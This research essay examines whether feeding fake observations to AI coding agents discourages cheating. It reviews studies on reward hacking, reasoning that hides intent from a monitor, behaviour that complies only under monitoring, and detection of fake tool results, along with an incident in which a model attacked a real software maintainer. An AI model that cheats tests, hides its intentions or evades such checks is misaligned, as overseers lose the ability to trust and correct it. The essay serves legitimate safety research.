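Ordinary training with a detector that caught 70% of lies still encouraged deception, even though 70% is well above the 33% recall beyond which lying should score lower on average than honesty. With a detector that caught 95%, training reduced deceptive emails from about 25% to 4.4%. Whether the weaker detector caught a lie depended on how the model told it, so the model could learn to lie in ways the detector missed. The comparison with the formula is approximate because the scores were used to train a separate reward model, which then scored the assistant.

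### Cheating that disappears from the reasoning

A penalty can also change what a model writes about its cheating more than it changes the cheating. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon Responsibly and Safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In 2025, Baker and colleagues had similarly found that penalising a model for cheating visible in its reasoning could obscure the reasoning without stopping the cheating.

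If an interceptor's judge reads the agent's reasoning to decide whether a command is an attempt to cheat, training could teach the agent to leave its intentions unstated. Suppose an agent writes that it will look for the published fix and then searches the version history. The judge flags the search, and the interceptor returns a fake history. If the agent runs the same search without explaining it, the judge may classify it as ordinary debugging, and the agent then sees the real history. The second rollout is more likely to pass, so training reinforces it. A judge that sees only the commands would avoid this incentive, but it would have less evidence for telling a cheating agent from an honest one.

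### Honest results that still teach cheating

When an agent recognises a fake observation and then repairs the bug, training rewards a rollout that contains both an intention to cheat and an honest result. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) tests whether rewarding this combination can increase cheating. It gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming tasks with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by writing a special case for it, which counted as cheating.

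The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it cheated 28% of the time. They kept only honest solutions and checked them by hand, which left 146 examples. They trained the model on these examples after removing the encouragement to cheat from the prompts. On new tasks of the same kind, the model cheated more than before training. When they trained it on honest solutions with the encouragement left in, it cheated less.

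The model's reasoning seems to have caused much of the effect. In half of the honest examples the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one was wrong. In some, it considered writing a special case before deciding against it. Training made this kind of reasoning more likely, along with the honest code.

People who replied to the experiment disagreed about what the training had reinforced. Alex Turner, who had suggested the idea behind it, saw it as confirming the argument of *Reward is not the optimization target* that training strengthens whatever thinking led to the rewarded answer. On this view, the model's habit of considering a cheat grew stronger even though it had rejected the cheat. Another respondent accepted that training makes a rewarded line of reasoning more likely, but doubted that it necessarily strengthens the process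 that first produced the text, arguing that it favours whatever produces the same text most easily.

A third reply was that the filtering might have distorted the examples. If the researchers kept honest solutions mainly from tasks that were hard to cheat on, talking about cheating might be the closest a model could come to cheating on those tasks. The researchers answered that they had sampled ten solutions for each task, so they could often find an honest one even where cheating was common. Several people suggested repeating the experiment with the reasoning removed from the examples, to see whether the code alone had any effect.

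If the reasoning is responsible, a developer who uses fakes would have to mask the agent's plan to look for the answer as well as the forbidden command. The plan comes before the command, and an honest repair afterwards would still reinforce the plan.

The experiment shows that this kind of learning is possible, but not that it is common. It depended on changing the prompt between generating the examples and training on them, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't do. The researchers say the mechanism almost certainly does not explain why leading models cheat today. The result also depended on how the model behaved before training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the same examples. Rewarding honest recoveries may therefore be riskier for an agent that seldom thinks of cheating than for one that cheats often.

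Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues later changed the prompt in the opposite direction. They had the model generate answers with a prompt telling it not to misbehave, then trained it on those answers with a prompt that allowed or encouraged misbehaviour. This reduced cheating compared with ordinary training, including in the experiment with the weaker lie detector. A developer could try the same with fake observations, but nobody seems to have done so.

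### Learning to distrust false results

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models access to tools and falsified what the tools returned. In one experiment, the models solved arithmetic problems by running code, and the researchers changed each number in the output by between 1% and 100%, sometimes also reversing its sign. On average, the models used the false number in their final answer 35.5% of the time. They did so almost as often on problems they could solve correctly without the tool.

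That average is close to a threshold in the worked example, where, at 80% recall, attempts to cheat stop being worthwhile once the agent believes more than about 36% of the fakes. One model believed 60% of the false outputs, which would give its attempts a pass rate of 33%, compared with 40% for honest work. Another believed only 5%, which would give 48%. If each model believed invented test results as often as it believed these outputs, the same interceptor would at first discourage cheating in the first model and encourage it in the second. The rates might differ, however, because a model can check arithmetic more easily than the expected output of an unfamiliar program.

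Yang and colleagues also tried to train models to rely less on false results, but the methods they tested helped only a little. Instructions to verify the results worked better. However, the tools in their experiments were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the models had only the results themselves to judge by. An agent trained with fake observations has an easier problem because the false results come mostly from forbidden commands, so it could learn to distrust only what those commands return. The limited success of the training is therefore only weak evidence that agents would find it hard to learn to discount fake observations.

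### A general rule or one tied to a cue

An agent that stops cheating during training may have learned not to cheat at all, or not to cheat only where it sees signs of supervision. Baum and colleagues argue that training can't distinguish these policies if every episode is supervised. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn the second.

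The researchers first fine-tuned Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to want to help as many people as possible, to treat rules as a means to an end and to understand how monitoring works. None of the fine-tuning material showed a model behaving differently when nobody was watching. They then used reinforcement learning to enforce business rules that made the model less helpful. In one environment, it had to recommend a paid plan to customers who needed only the free one. Every training episode included a file with a notice that someone was monitoring the session, so a model that followed the rule only under monitoring would have earned the same reward as one that always followed it.

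The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model followed each rule with and without monitoring, averaged over four runs.

| Rule | Gap before reinforcement learning | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the paid plan | 10 | 95 |
| Skip code checks for users who don't pay | 1 | 61 |
| Withhold answers on sensitive topics | 18 | 43 |

A control model without the implanted goals went through the same reinforcement learning. It showed no such gap in two of the environments and only some in the third. Since both models were trained on the same reward, the difference in the policies they learned came from the goals and beliefs they brought into training.

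The learned policy responded to the idea of monitoring more than to a particular file. The gap persisted when the researchers tested each trained model in the other two environments, moved the information to a different file, or put it in a sentence in the prompt. It did not appear in tests of whether the model would protect itself from replacement. Training lasted only 20 steps, and in some runs the gap had begun to shrink by the end, so longer training might have produced general compliance.

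These environments contained cues that the agent was being watched. An open refusal also gives the agent such a cue, as does a fake observation that it recognises, but a convincing fake does not. If agents generally learn to recognise fakes during training, the advantage of a hidden interceptor will be temporary.

An open refusal tells the agent that the action is forbidden, but knowing the rule may not help much while breaking it is still rewarded. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models on programming problems with a test system that the models could fool. The prompt described three ways to fool it, and different versions ranged from requesting these tricks to prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating but didn't prevent it. One of the models could still identify the tricks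 as cheating when asked, yet described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating. The environment rewarded every successful trick, so the result is weaker evidence about environments where an interceptor catches most of them.

Other training designed to improve behaviour has also had narrow effects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage work and fake good behaviour. After safety training on chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. An earlier study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), deliberately trained models to deceive when they saw a trigger, and the deception survived later safety training. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues point out that those models learned the conditional behaviour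 from demonstrations, so the study doesn't show that such behaviour would arise without demonstrations.

The effect of the penalties in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, did carry over to other programming tests. How far training generalises may depend on the model as well as the method. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on examples of 13 kinds of cheating and testing them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for cheating, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B both found about 35% of the new exploits. When it did not, GPT-OSS still cheated about 25% of the time and Qwen less than 5%. Both models could cheat in unfamiliar ways, but only GPT-OSS had developed much of a general tendency to do so. Avoidance of cheating might also generalise differently between models, although EleutherAI did not test that.

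### How to test fake observations directly

A direct test would need an environment that records every attempt to cheat, including those the interceptor lets through. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* describes how to build one. A layer of software sits between the agent and the task, handles every file command and includes leaks that the researchers planted. Because this layer records each read of a planted answer, nobody has to judge afterwards whether the agent cheated. It could also set the interceptor's recall exactly, by intercepting a chosen share of these reads and returning the real answer for the rest.

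Its games would suit a cheap pilot experiment. In Wordle, the agent has a limited number of guesses to find a hidden word, and the leak is a file that contains the word. A convincing fake file would give a wrong word that fits all the clues so far, while a crude one would give the same word every time. The agent can still win without cheating, and the researchers can make cheating more tempting by allowing fewer guesses. They could then repeat the test on software repairs, which are closer to what developers care about.

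All the copies should start from a model that already cheats about half the time, because training is slow to change something a model almost never or almost always does. Researchers could produce such a model by first training it briefly without an interceptor. GPT-OSS 20B looks like a better choice than a Qwen 3 model because its cheating spreads more readily to new exploits, which leaves more for the interceptor to reduce. The prompt should state plainly that the file is off limits, so that reading it breaks a rule the agent knows.

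The researchers would then continue training the copies under different conditions.

| Condition | What an intercepted read returns | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No interceptor | The real answer | Shows how cheating develops without intervention |
| Open refusal | A message that the file is off limits | Adds information about the rule |
| Missing file | "File not found" | Withholds the answer without saying why |
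| Crude fake | The same dummy text each time | Shows the effect of a fake that is easy to recognise |
| Convincing fake | A false answer that fits the rest of the task | Shows the effect of belief |
| Penalty | The real answer, followed by a deduction | Provides a response known to reduce detected cheating |

Recall should be the same, for example 80%, wherever there is an interceptor or a penalty. In one set of runs, the misses should be random, so that the agent can't learn to cause them. In another, the interceptor should always miss a particular route, such as moving the answer file to a new name before reading it. Comparing the two sets would separate rerouting from the effect of imperfect recall.

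With six conditions, both kinds of miss and ten runs of each, the test would need 120 runs, or slightly fewer because the kind of miss makes no difference without an interceptor. Wong and colleagues' preliminary runs each took about three hours on four Nvidia H200 chips. At that rate, 120 runs would take 1,440 chip-hours, although a larger model and longer rollouts could make the figure several times higher. Ten runs per condition is enough to detect only large differences in how many runs end in cheating. If all ten runs in one condition ended in cheating, the difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if five or fewer did in the other.

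After training, the researchers would switch off the interceptor and the penalty, then count the model's attempts to read the answer, both directly and by the route the interceptor missed. They would also plant a genuine answer that looks suspicious and a false one that looks convincing, to see whether the model discounts the answers it finds. Each test should start with an empty history, because in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models that remembered earlier games in a series almost always cheated again after cheating once.

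The tests should include leaks that never appeared in training. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of AI agents, lists several that its developers found in public coding environments. One environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, another left the published fix in the version history, and a third kept reference solutions on a separate branch of the code. An agent that used none of these leaks after training with a single forbidden file would have learned something fairly general. The researchers should also run the same tests with and without a note saying someone is monitoring the session.

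The possible lessons predict different results once the interceptor is off.

| What the agent learned | Direct reads of the answer | Reads by the missed route | Use of the answers it reads | New kinds of leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General avoidance | Rare | Rare | Too few reads to tell | Rarely used |
| Avoidance tied to supervision | Rare with the monitoring note, common without it | Same pattern | Uses most answers | Same pattern |
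| Discounting | Common | No particular increase | Rejects answers that look fake | Used if they look genuine |
| Rerouting | Rare | Common | Uses most answers | Often used |
| Nothing about cheating | Common | As before training | Uses most answers | Used as before |

An agent could combine several of these, for instance by rerouting and checking what it finds. Researchers should measure its ability to solve tasks without cheating separately, on tasks without leaks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports how often models win the games in which they don't cheat, but this measure overstates the ability of a model that cheats mainly on hard games.

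The worked example implies that, at 80% recall with random misses, agents that get refusals should keep cheating, because their attempts still pass more often than honest work does. Agents that get convincing fakes should begin to stop cheating, while those that get crude fakes should soon behave like the refusal group. If the refusal group cheated less than the group that saw only missing files, learning that an action is forbidden would have its own effect, which the calculation leaves out.

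Testing only the finished models could miss the most important change, because cheating might fall early in training and then return if agents gradually learn to recognise convincing fakes. The researchers should save copies of the model throughout each run and measure how often it tries to cheat and how often it treats the result as real, to see whether the attempts died out before it learned to tell real results from fake ones.

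## Whether models notice fake results, and what deceiving them costs

An agent can learn to discount fake results only if it can tell them from real ones. Most related research concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested rather than put to real use. Spotting a fake result is a different skill, because a coding agent may know that it is in training and still believe a fake test file, or it may think its situation is real and still doubt one odd result.

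### How often models notice

The closest measurements come from simulations in which every tool result is false. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built one to find out whether models would attack outsiders to finish a hacking exercise. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model stands in for the computer and makes up an output for each command the tested model issues, including replies from public websites.

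In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran 100 such scenarios on eight models and searched the models' written reasoning for doubts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%. Each of the other six models did so in less than 10%.

A model that rarely notices any single fake result can still be likely to notice one over a long run. Astra's runs typically lasted 146 turns when they used the whole budget. If its chance of noticing were independent and equal on each turn, 1.5% per turn would be enough to produce the 89% rate. An interceptor may fake only one result in a rollout, so even Astra might believe it. On the other hand, a list of test cases is easier to check than most command output.

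The simulation also contained no real tools, so a model that called everything fake would have scored 100%. A little evidence about false alarms in real work comes from OpenAI, which reported a simulation-awareness rate of 0.76% in its own internal traffic, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. The tasks were different, so comparing the two rates doesn't show how well any one model separates fake results from real ones.

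### Awareness that models don't express

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models from several companies eight kinds of task with a loophole, then looked for text in which a model suspected a test. Such text was extremely rare, but they treat the rate as a lower bound on how often models suspected a test, because models may do so without saying it and because most of the companies showed outsiders little of the models' reasoning.

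In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.3-70B whether it was being evaluated, supplied the answer "yes" or "no", and recorded its internal activations in each case. They used the average difference between the two sets of activations as a probe that scores any text by how test-like it appears to the model. Given one description of testing and one of real use, the probe ranked them correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 58% for a classifier based on length. On four sets of prompts that researchers use to test for deception, it classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as test-like.

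Models rarely voiced suspicion, so the probe result may mean that they can be suspicious without saying so, but the two studies used different models and prompts. The probe may also respond more to style than to any belief about the situation. It tended to misclassify mathematics questions from real users as tests, presumably because they resemble benchmark problems.

In AISI's simulations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Some of that gap may come from the question itself, which prompts the model to consider the possibility.

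| What researchers measured | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stated that tool results were fabricated | GPT-6 Astra | 89% |
| Stated that tool results were fabricated | GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% |
| Suspected an alignment test without a prompt | Mythos 5 | 2% |
| Identified an alignment test when asked | Mythos 5 | 45% |
| Internal activity classed deception tests as test-like | Llama-3.3-70B | 37–100%, depending on the test |

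A developer could train a similar probe on real and fake tool results and check during training whether the agent's activations begin to separate them. This might reveal that the agent is discounting fake results before it writes anything about doing so.

### Noticing without acting on it

AISI became interested in these questions after an incident in July 2026. During a hacking exercise with open internet access, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs. Mythos 5 had described the people it attacked as "personas" who were part of the exercise.

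In October, Järviniemi and colleagues published a replay in which they edited Mythos 5's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code, then let the model continue with simulated tools. They made up to 16 edits, each stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. About four edits were enough for the model, when asked directly, to acknowledge more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet the edits did not reduce how often it attacked, and it continued in every run that contained all 16. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in all but 3 of 25 runs.

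Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep, and a computer clock set to 2026, the year Mythos 5 was released. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They suspect that training had favoured whatever beliefs helped the model complete tasks, but they could not confirm this without access to the training process.

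A coding agent with the same bias would accept a convenient answer file too readily and dismiss an inconvenient error message as an artefact of the environment. Training with fake observations would correct the first habit, since the agent loses reward when it believes a fake. Järviniemi's results give less reason to expect it to correct the second habit outside training.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* examines an earlier case, OpenAI's o3 before its safety training. Researchers had noticed that the model often correctly identified an alignment test, reasoned about it at length and then chose the misaligned action anyway. They built a simpler test in which the prompt contained an instruction and a hint that the grader would reward an odd number. Late in training, the model sometimes followed the hint even when told that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted.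 It also did so when warned that a human would read its reasoning, and in some of these cases it decided that the warning was a bluff.

Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour look better than it is. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of AISI's simulated runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. Anyone who tests a coding agent after training it with fake results will have the same difficulty, because an agent that leaves the answer file alone may have learned to avoid it or may have recognised the test.

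A signal inside the model also doesn't necessarily affect what it does. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 59% to 16%. They then altered its activations along the direction their probe had found, hoping to restore its performance by changing its internal representation of being tested. This recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, whereas adding a sentence suggesting real use to the prompt recovered 83%.

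### What makes a fake believable

A fake result is most likely to fail when it has to match something the agent can check. In AISI's simulation, the language model that simulated the computer made mistakes with hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's exact contents. Souly and colleagues gave this simulator tools to calculate them. They also told the simulator to rewrite a result when the tested model spotted an inconsistency, and let it rewind the run to before the mistake.

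A developer could try something similar in training by discarding every rollout in which the agent says a result is fake. As with penalties on written reasoning, agents could learn to stop saying so while still discounting the results, and the developer would no longer be able to see them doing it.

Even with these improvements, Astra found genuine errors, including a bug in a simulated CAPTCHA. It also claimed to find errors that reviewers could not confirm, once because it had miscounted a file fingerprint. Mythos 5 drew opposite conclusions from similar evidence. In one run it took a valid security certificate as proof that it had reached the real GitHub, and in another it decided that the certificate was part of the simulation. Careful construction makes a fake harder to expose, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will believe it.

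A fake test file would have to survive at least three checks:

- **Earlier files.** If a directory listing showed a test file of 4,000 bytes, a fake of 900 bytes is suspicious. The version-control system also stores a hash of each file it tracks, and the fake must match that too.
- **Repetition.** The agent may print the file, search it for a word and then open it with a script. All three should show the same contents, and if the agent edits the file, the edit should still be there later.
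- **The agent's own work.** The agent can run its solution on the listed inputs and compare the outputs.

If the developer puts a decoy file on the disk before the rollout, repeated reads return the same contents. Adding the decoy to the version history also keeps it consistent with earlier files. But this works only for files that the developer knows about in advance. If the agent tries to download a fix from the internet, the interceptor has to generate a response during the rollout.

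Fakes are hardest to pass off when the agent can check them against its own work, because a fake has to be wrong to withhold the answer. An agent that is better at the task will recognise more of these wrong outputs. Fakes should therefore be most convincing on tasks the agent can't solve, where it is also most likely to try cheating.

### A fake list that contradicts the task

Suppose the agent has to repair a function that divides a bill, in whole cents, among several people. The task description says that the shares must add up to the total, so 1,000 cents split among three people should give 334, 333 and 333. The agent opens the forbidden test file, and the interceptor returns an invented list. One entry gives the expected shares for the same bill as 333, 333 and 333, which is one cent short of the total.

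The contradiction does not prove the list is fake, because real tests have faults too. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay on why models persist in reward hacking, cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified tasks. In 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for something the description never specified.

The agent's conclusion should depend on how common it expects fakes to be. Suppose that half of fake lists contain such a contradiction and a tenth of genuine ones do. An agent that has rarely seen a fake might expect 1% of lists to be invented, and the contradiction would raise that estimate only to about 5%. After long training at 80% recall, the same contradiction would raise it from 80% to 95%. An agent can therefore learn to recognize fakes without getting any better at finding flaws in them, just by learning that they are common.

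The agent could trust the list, change the function so that it loses the cent, and fail the genuine tests. It can still pass them if it trusts the description instead.

It could also hedge by writing a correct general function with a special case that returns the listed output for the listed input. This code fails if the genuine tests include splitting 1,000 cents among three people. If they use other amounts, it passes, and training rewards both opening the file and writing special cases. The designer can prevent this by giving the fake list the same inputs as the genuine tests, with wrong outputs. The fake list would still reveal which inputs the tests use, though that leaks less than the real outputs would.

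Models don't always follow a problem's description when a test contradicts it. In one task that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues designed, the model had three attempts at a programming problem with one wrong test, and saw the expected output after each attempt. The models often wrote code that satisfied the wrong test, even though they could have declined to submit anything. The wrong test counted towards passing in that experiment, whereas a fake list does not. But a model that has learned from such environments that the visible tests decide the score may at first follow a fake list even if it judges the list to be wrong.

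A subtler fake would not contradict anything. If the description did not say who pays the extra cent, the list could assign it to the last person when the genuine tests assign it to the first. The agent could not tell from the description alone that the list was fake. But an honest agent would also have to guess who pays, so this kind of task gives the agent more reason to look for the tests.

### The cost to trust

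An agent might learn from fake results to distrust its tools in general, but training gives it little reason to do so while fakes are rare. Suppose each rollout contains 50 tool calls, and one rollout in twenty contains one fake result. Then only 0.1% of results are fake, and an agent that double-checked everything would waste far more effort than it saved. The agent is more likely to learn to distrust particular commands, including some useful ones if the interceptor flags honest actions by mistake.

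The style of the fakes could also matter. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* suggests that training environments from different suppliers contain simulated users who behave inconsistently, so models learn to recognise each environment and adapt their behaviour to it. The essay says it has no direct evidence for this. If it is right, interceptors that each produce fakes in their own way could likewise teach the agent where fakes occur rather than that cheating is wrong.

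A more serious risk is that the agent learns to explain away inconvenient results. Mythos 5 already did this with evidence about real people, and an agent that had met many fakes would have more grounds for doing it. We don't know whether training with fakes makes the habit worse, but an agent's mistaken belief that it is in a simulation can clearly be harmful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

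The other objection concerns the developer's credibility. Lukas Finnveden set it out in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* in August 2025. Developers may one day want to make genuine offers to an AI system, such as payment for evidence that its goals differ from theirs. The system would have little way to check such an offer, because developers control what it sees and remembers and already test it on made-up scenarios. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* builds on this argument, adding that a system might suspect that someone had manipulated its judgement of the offer.

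Finnveden does not conclude that developers should stop deceiving AI systems altogether. On this view, honeypots and false information that hinders subversion need not ruin a developer's credibility, because they look quite different from a negotiation. The essay proposes three policies that would protect the cases that matter:

- Developers never lie to AI systems about deals, or stage fake ones.
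- They choose a fixed phrase, the honesty string, and never deceive a system when that phrase is present. They also stop ordinary users from including it in their messages.
- They compensate systems that lose out by helping them, especially if the systems were acting on false information.

Fake observations are compatible with all three, as long as no rollout containing a fake also contains the honesty string or resembles an offer.

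The need for realism justifies deception better in testing than in training. A test has to look real because its purpose is to show what the model does when it believes in the situation. In training, a refusal or a missing file keeps the answer from the agent just as well as a fake does. Defenders of fakes can also argue that an invented file harms no one, but the developer still needs some evidence that a false answer teaches a better lesson, and no published experiment provides it.

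The claim about harm is stronger, because the file misleads nobody outside the training environment. The agents harmed most are honest ones whose commands the interceptor misjudges. Finnveden accepts that deceiving AI systems may sometimes be wrong if their interests matter morally, but considers honeypots acceptable when a company otherwise tries to treat its systems fairly.

The essay also suggests a compromise in which the system is told that some of what it sees is false, but not which parts. For example, the prompt for a coding task could state that commands that look for the hidden tests may return false results. This wouldn't necessarily weaken the deterrent, since in theory distrust doesn't help an agent that can't tell fakes from real leaks. It would also tell the agent the rule and give it less reason to doubt its other tools.

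Nobody seems to have tested such an announcement with an interceptor, but some evidence suggests that plain rules help. In the ten scenarios where Astra misbehaved most, Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with unsanctioned actions against outsiders fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49.

### Rewarding agents for reporting loopholes

A developer could instead reward the agent for disclosing ways to cheat. The agent would have a tool for reporting that a task is exploitable, and a confirmed report would receive a slightly higher reward than passing the tests, say 1.1 instead of 1. To prove its claim, the agent could submit two nearly identical solutions, both plainly wrong, one of which passes because of the loophole. Other models would judge the report, and a person would confirm it before the developer repaired the environment.

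In the worked example, an agent with the real leaked answer passes 95% of the time. If rejected reports earned nothing, reporting would earn more reward on average than cheating once the judges accepted more than 86% of true reports, even without an interceptor. Rewarding reports would also encourage agents to search for loopholes, and it could make them better at finding ones they then choose to exploit. To discourage false reports, the developer could include some environments known to be secure and penalise agents that repeatedly claim otherwise.

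A bonus for reporting could be combined with fake results, provided that reporting a fake also earns the bonus. An agent that recognised a fake would then gain more by reporting it than by ignoring it. The reporting bonus has not been tested, with or without fakes.

Letting an agent report that it can't complete a task is simpler, and researchers have tested this on models that were already trained. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a task in which a needed file was empty, and recorded whether they invented an answer. When the prompt told them to skip anything they couldn't solve, invented answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok, which still produced them 7% of the time. The option helped less with programming problems that contained a wrong test. The models received no reward for stopping, so the experiment doesn't show what training with such a reward would achieve.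 *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that many training environments reward only persistence, because they have no simulated user to accept an admission of failure, and so the model learns never to stop.

*Why don't we just give AI the answers?* goes further and proposes that developers put genuine answers somewhere outside the training environment, where an agent that had broken out could get them in exchange for identifying itself. The developer would learn about the escape, and the agent would have less reason to attack anyone else's systems. The proposal is untried, and its author worries most that it would reinforce reward hacking by making it easier.

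It also depends on the agent believing that the answers are real. One reader suggested putting a hash of the correct answer in the task prompt so the agent could check what it received. Another pointed out that an agent could recover a short answer from the hash by trying every possibility. An agent trained with fake observations would have particular reason to doubt the answers, since it would have learned that those found in forbidden places are often false.

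## How attackers learned to recognise honeypots and sandboxes

Experiments with decoys usually last hours or days, but attackers on the internet have had decades to get used to honeypots. Researchers have measured how easily attackers can tell honeypots from real systems and, less thoroughly, how many attackers try. These measurements show what can happen when the same fakes stay in use for years, as an interceptor's might over a long training run.

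### A tool for spammers

In the early 2000s, spammers hid the origin of their mail by sending it through open relays and proxies, which are servers that pass on messages or connections for anyone. Defenders set up honeypots that looked like these servers but did not deliver the spam. In 2004, Neal Krawetz described the spammers' response, a commercial program called Honeypot Hunter. It sent mail through a suspected honeypot and checked whether the mail arrived.

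In *Commercial anti-honeypot tool*, a message to a mailing list for honeypot operators, KeyFocus (2004) reported trying a program for detecting honeypots. The program's maker, Send Safe, also sold bulk-mailing software at $10 per million messages, so its customers had a reason to avoid servers that discarded their mail.

The operators immediately discussed countermeasures. The program had its test message sent back to the computer it was running on, so a honeypot could recognise the test and deliver that one message. Someone objected that the program could instead collect the message at an unrelated address. KeyFocus answered that the current version did not do this, but it expected the program's makers to "smarten up".

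Honeypot Hunter tested whether the server did what a spammer needed and ignored how it looked. A honeypot can't pass this test without helping the spammer, just as an interceptor can't return the right answer without helping the agent cheat. But the spammer could get a clear result from one test message with almost no effort, while a coding agent has to wait for the final tests to learn whether an answer file was genuine, unless it can check the contents against its own work.

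### Scanning the internet for honeypots

By 2018, researchers could contact most of the internet's addresses from a single computer and count the honeypots they recognised. Three studies did so: *Bitter Harvest* (Vetterl and Clayton, 2018), *Detect Me If You... Oh Wait* (Morishita, Hoizumi and colleagues, 2019) and *Gotta catch 'em all* (Srinivasa, Pedersen and Vasilomanolakis, 2021).

| Study | Honeypot programs covered | Honeypots found | Evidence about errors |
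|---|---|---|---|
| Vetterl and Clayton | 9 | 7,605 | Equal error rate of 1.83% for one protocol |
| Morishita and colleagues | 14 | 19,208 | No false matches among known real servers |
| Srinivasa and colleagues | 9 | 21,855 | No error rate, but no operator disputed a finding |

The studies covered different programs and services, so the rising totals don't show that honeypots became more common or easier to find.

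In the laboratory, Vetterl and Clayton first compared honeypots with the real software for remote logins (the protocols SSH and Telnet) and web pages (HTTP). For SSH, they sent more than 11 million variations of the opening messages to each of 14 real and imitation versions of the software, and measured how similar the replies were. They then sent the variation that best separated real from fake to servers across the internet. This variation could expose a honeypot before the visitor logged in.

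Vetterl and Clayton's method had an equal error rate of 1.83%, meaning that it wrongly flagged real servers and missed honeypots at that same rate. This figure covers only SSH servers whose replies already resembled a honeypot's, and the labels used to check the method came from a stricter version of the same comparison. For Telnet and HTTP, they counted only exact matches, and a second probe confirmed 97% of them.

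Morishita and colleagues used a much simpler method. They searched internet-wide scans for 20 signatures, 17 that they wrote and three from Nmap, a scanning tool. Each signature describes something a honeypot program sends by default, such as a greeting, a stock web page or an unusual error message. None of the signatures matched the servers behind 10,000 popular websites or several other sets of real servers.

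This test can't rule out a large number of false matches, because the scan covered 65 million web servers. Finding none among about 8,600 web servers is consistent with an error rate of up to 0.035%, which would produce more than 20,000 false matches in the full scan. That many are unlikely, since the signatures came from the honeypots' own default text, and three network operators confirmed that the honeypots found in their networks were real.

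Srinivasa and colleagues combined many such checks and counted a server as a honeypot only if every relevant check agreed. The method detected all the honeypots in their laboratory. They could not calculate the method's error rate on the internet, because nobody has a list of the honeypots there. They wrote to 939 contact addresses for the servers they had flagged and had received no reports of mistakes by the time they submitted the paper, although people may have ignored the message.

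About 98% of the honeypots whose settings Srinivasa and colleagues examined still had the default configuration. The share among all honeypots may be lower, because the checks are better at finding honeypots that nobody has customised.

### Why one flaw exposes thousands of honeypots

A protocol's standard tells programs how to communicate but leaves some details open. OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH server, fills the unused space in one of its opening messages with zeros. Two popular honeypots, Kippo and Cowrie, used random bytes. OpenSSH had once done the same, and the honeypot developers missed the change. The difference has no effect on the connection, so a developer testing whether the honeypot works would never notice it.

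Kippo and Cowrie got this behaviour from a shared library that handles the SSH protocol. Its developers never promised to reproduce OpenSSH byte for byte. Every honeypot built on the library has the same flaw, even if its operator has given it a unique and elaborate file system. An attacker can therefore study one copy in private, find one difference from OpenSSH and use it to recognise all the others.

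Fixing that difference would not help for long, since Vetterl and Clayton found thousands more. They argue that honeypots should handle the protocol with the same code as the system they imitate. They built a modified version of OpenSSH that does this for Cowrie, so Cowrie only has to imitate what comes after the connection.

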